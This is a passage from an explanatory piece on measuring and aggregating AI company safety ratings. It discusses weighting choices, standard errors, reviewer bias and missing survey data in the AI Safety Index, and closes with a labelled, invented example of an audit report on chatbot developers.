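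The next table applies the method to the change in the AI Safety Index between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. It varies only two choices, so no random sampling is needed. One is whether to include Mistral, which joined in the Summer 2026 edition. The other is whether to weight all companies equally or, in both editions, give the three leaders a hypothetical 80% of the weight, split equally among them, with the other companies sharing the remaining 20% equally.

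| | Same eight companies | Mistral included |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Leaders have 80% of the weight | −0.08 | −0.09 |

The average falls in all four cases. The mean change is −0.22 in the two cases with equal weights and −0.09 in the two with weights that favour the leaders. By the formula, the weights account for about 73% of the variance and the choice of panel for about 18%. The remaining tenth comes from their interaction, because Mistral affects the average less when it belongs to a group that shares only 20% of the weight.

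However, this test covers only the options the analyst included. Both weightings keep the leaders' share fixed, or reduce it slightly when Mistral joins. If their share had grown from 70% to 80%, the average for the eight companies would have risen by 0.05. An analyst who wants to claim that the industry's average fell regardless of the weights must therefore also try weights that change over time.

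### Errors in the scores

Sensitivity analysis of the weights doesn't cover errors in the scores. Publishers sometimes try to represent these with a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of scores. For the nine Summer 2026 scores, that is 0.85 ÷ √9, or 0.28 grade points.

This number estimates how much the average would vary if the Future of Life Institute drew nine companies at random from a large population of similar ones. But the institute chose the companies deliberately, and if the question is only about these nine, there is no sampling error to estimate.

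A standard error used this way can also lead to a false conclusion about a trend. The average published score of the eight companies in both editions fell by 0.16. Because the standard error of the change was 0.09, the fall isn't statistically significant by the usual 5% test, and an analyst might wrongly report that there was no clear decline. It is uncertain whether the scores reflect the companies' practices, but a standard error based on differences between companies doesn't measure that uncertainty.

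AISI's use of standard errors is easier to justify. For each model, AISI calculates the success rate on every task, usually over ten attempts, and then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. The tasks represent a larger set that AISI could have written, so the result helps show how precisely AISI has measured that model's performance, but it doesn't measure how typical the chosen models are.

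Reviewers are an important source of error in the AI Safety Index. In a simple model of one domain, k reviewers each grade all n companies. Their general strictness has a standard deviation of τ, and their individual grades also vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the error in the average across companies is then

τ² ÷ k + σ² ÷ (kn)

Grading more companies reduces the error from random variation but not the error from differences in reviewers' strictness, because a strict reviewer lowers every company's grade. For example, with four reviewers, nine companies, and τ and σ both equal to 0.4 points, differences in strictness contribute an error of about 0.2 points and random variation about 0.07.

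Changes in the review panel can affect trends, and two reviewers left before the Summer 2026 edition while one joined. Suppose each domain has four reviewers and a new one is 0.4 points stricter than the person they replaced. If this happens in every domain, all the scores and their average fall by 0.1. That is more than half of the actual fall for the eight companies, but the standard error across companies would not change.

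The Future of Life Institute could estimate this effect without publishing anyone's grades. It could calculate the change using only reviewers who graded both editions, and report how the average moves when it leaves out each reviewer in turn.

Neither test would detect a bias that all the reviewers share. Axios notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. Their concerns may be justified, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A constant shared bias would affect the level of the average more than its trend.

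Companies also provide different amounts of evidence. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey. Those four average 0.58, and the five that answered average 1.83. The gap doesn't show how much not answering lowers a score, because companies with weak practices may be less willing to answer questions about them. The Future of Life Institute says its reliance on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

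Refusing to answer has a direct effect on one indicator, survey engagement. If a reviewer weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, dropping from the top grade to zero on that indicator would lower the overall score by about 0.07 points. Losing evidence for the other indicators could lower it more. If complete answers would have raised each of the four companies' scores by 0.3, the nine-company average would have been 1.41 instead of 1.27.

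xAI is a particular concern because it failed to submit a survey for the first time since the first edition, and its score fell by 0.52. Some of that fall may reflect missing evidence. An index could test this by rescoring the previous edition without xAI's survey answers.

Survey answers can also make a company look better than it is. The institute can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

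### Whether to publish a combined figure

A combined figure adds least when the panel is small and every developer's score is public. Nine scores fit in one row of a table and show much more than an average of 1.27. The Future of Life Institute describes the industry without an average. It reports that three companies failed, that Existential Safety is the weakest domain and that four companies weakened their pledges to pause.

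Supporters of a headline number can reply that people remember and repeat it. Exame put the fall in the transparency average in a headline, and Stanford made it one of the eight highlights in its chapter on responsible AI, whereas few readers would have noticed a table of 13 scores.

But named results can get attention too. Axios's story on the AI Safety Index led with the weakened commitments and then gave companies' grades, with no industry average. Named scores also seem likely to put more pressure on each company than an average would. A company that gained 13 points on the transparency index would raise the 13-company average by only one point, and nobody at the company is responsible for the average.

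There is little direct evidence about which kind of figure changes companies' behaviour. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey is already influencing discussions inside companies. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the influence came from questions asked of individual companies.

Some questions need a combined figure. A government planning for harm from chatbots needs to know how many dangerous answers users receive in total. A legislature deciding whether to replace voluntary commitments may want to know how well they work across the industry. If publishers can't name developers for security or legal reasons, a combined figure may be all the public can get.

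The best default is probably to publish individual scores first and add a combined figure only for questions that readers can't answer from those scores. The case for a combined figure is stronger for rates of harm than for averages of expert grades.

### A model report

In this invented example, a national audit office reports on five chatbot developers. Each receives a safety score out of 100.

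The user-weighted average safety score of four chatbot developers rose from 51.5 in June 2025 to 56.8 in June 2026, mainly because Arden, which has the highest score, gained users. Three of the four developers scored slightly lower than the year before, and their unweighted average stayed at 47.5.

| | Score, 2025 | Score, 2026 | Weekly users, 2025 | Weekly users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 70 | 68 | 100 million | 300 million |
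| Birch | 50 | 48 | 200 million | 210 million |
| Cedar | 40 | 46 | 60 million | 60 million |
| Dogwood | 30 | 28 | 40 million | 30 million |
| Elm | – | 22 | – | 40 million |

The user-weighted average is the expected score of the developer of a randomly chosen user's chatbot. The user numbers come from one market research firm's surveys each June. Changes in developers' scores lowered the average by 1.0 point, and changes in their shares of users raised it by 6.3 points. Most of Arden's growth came from people who hadn't used any of these chatbots before.

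Elm joined the audit in 2026, and no developer left. Including Elm lowers the 2026 average to 54.6 when weighted by users and 42.4 when unweighted. The auditors added two questions in 2026 but left them out of these scores.

Dogwood didn't return its questionnaire in 2026, so the auditors scored it on public documents and gave no points for unanswered questions. If they had carried forward its 2025 answers, it would have scored 33. The 2026 average for the four developers would have been 0.25 points higher when weighted by users and 1.25 points higher unweighted.

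Two auditors scored each developer separately, and their totals typically differed by about 3 points. The 2-point drops at Arden, Birch and Dogwood may therefore be scoring error. The user-weighted average would have risen by 6.5 points even if no developer's score had changed. Without Arden, it would have risen by only 0.3 points.
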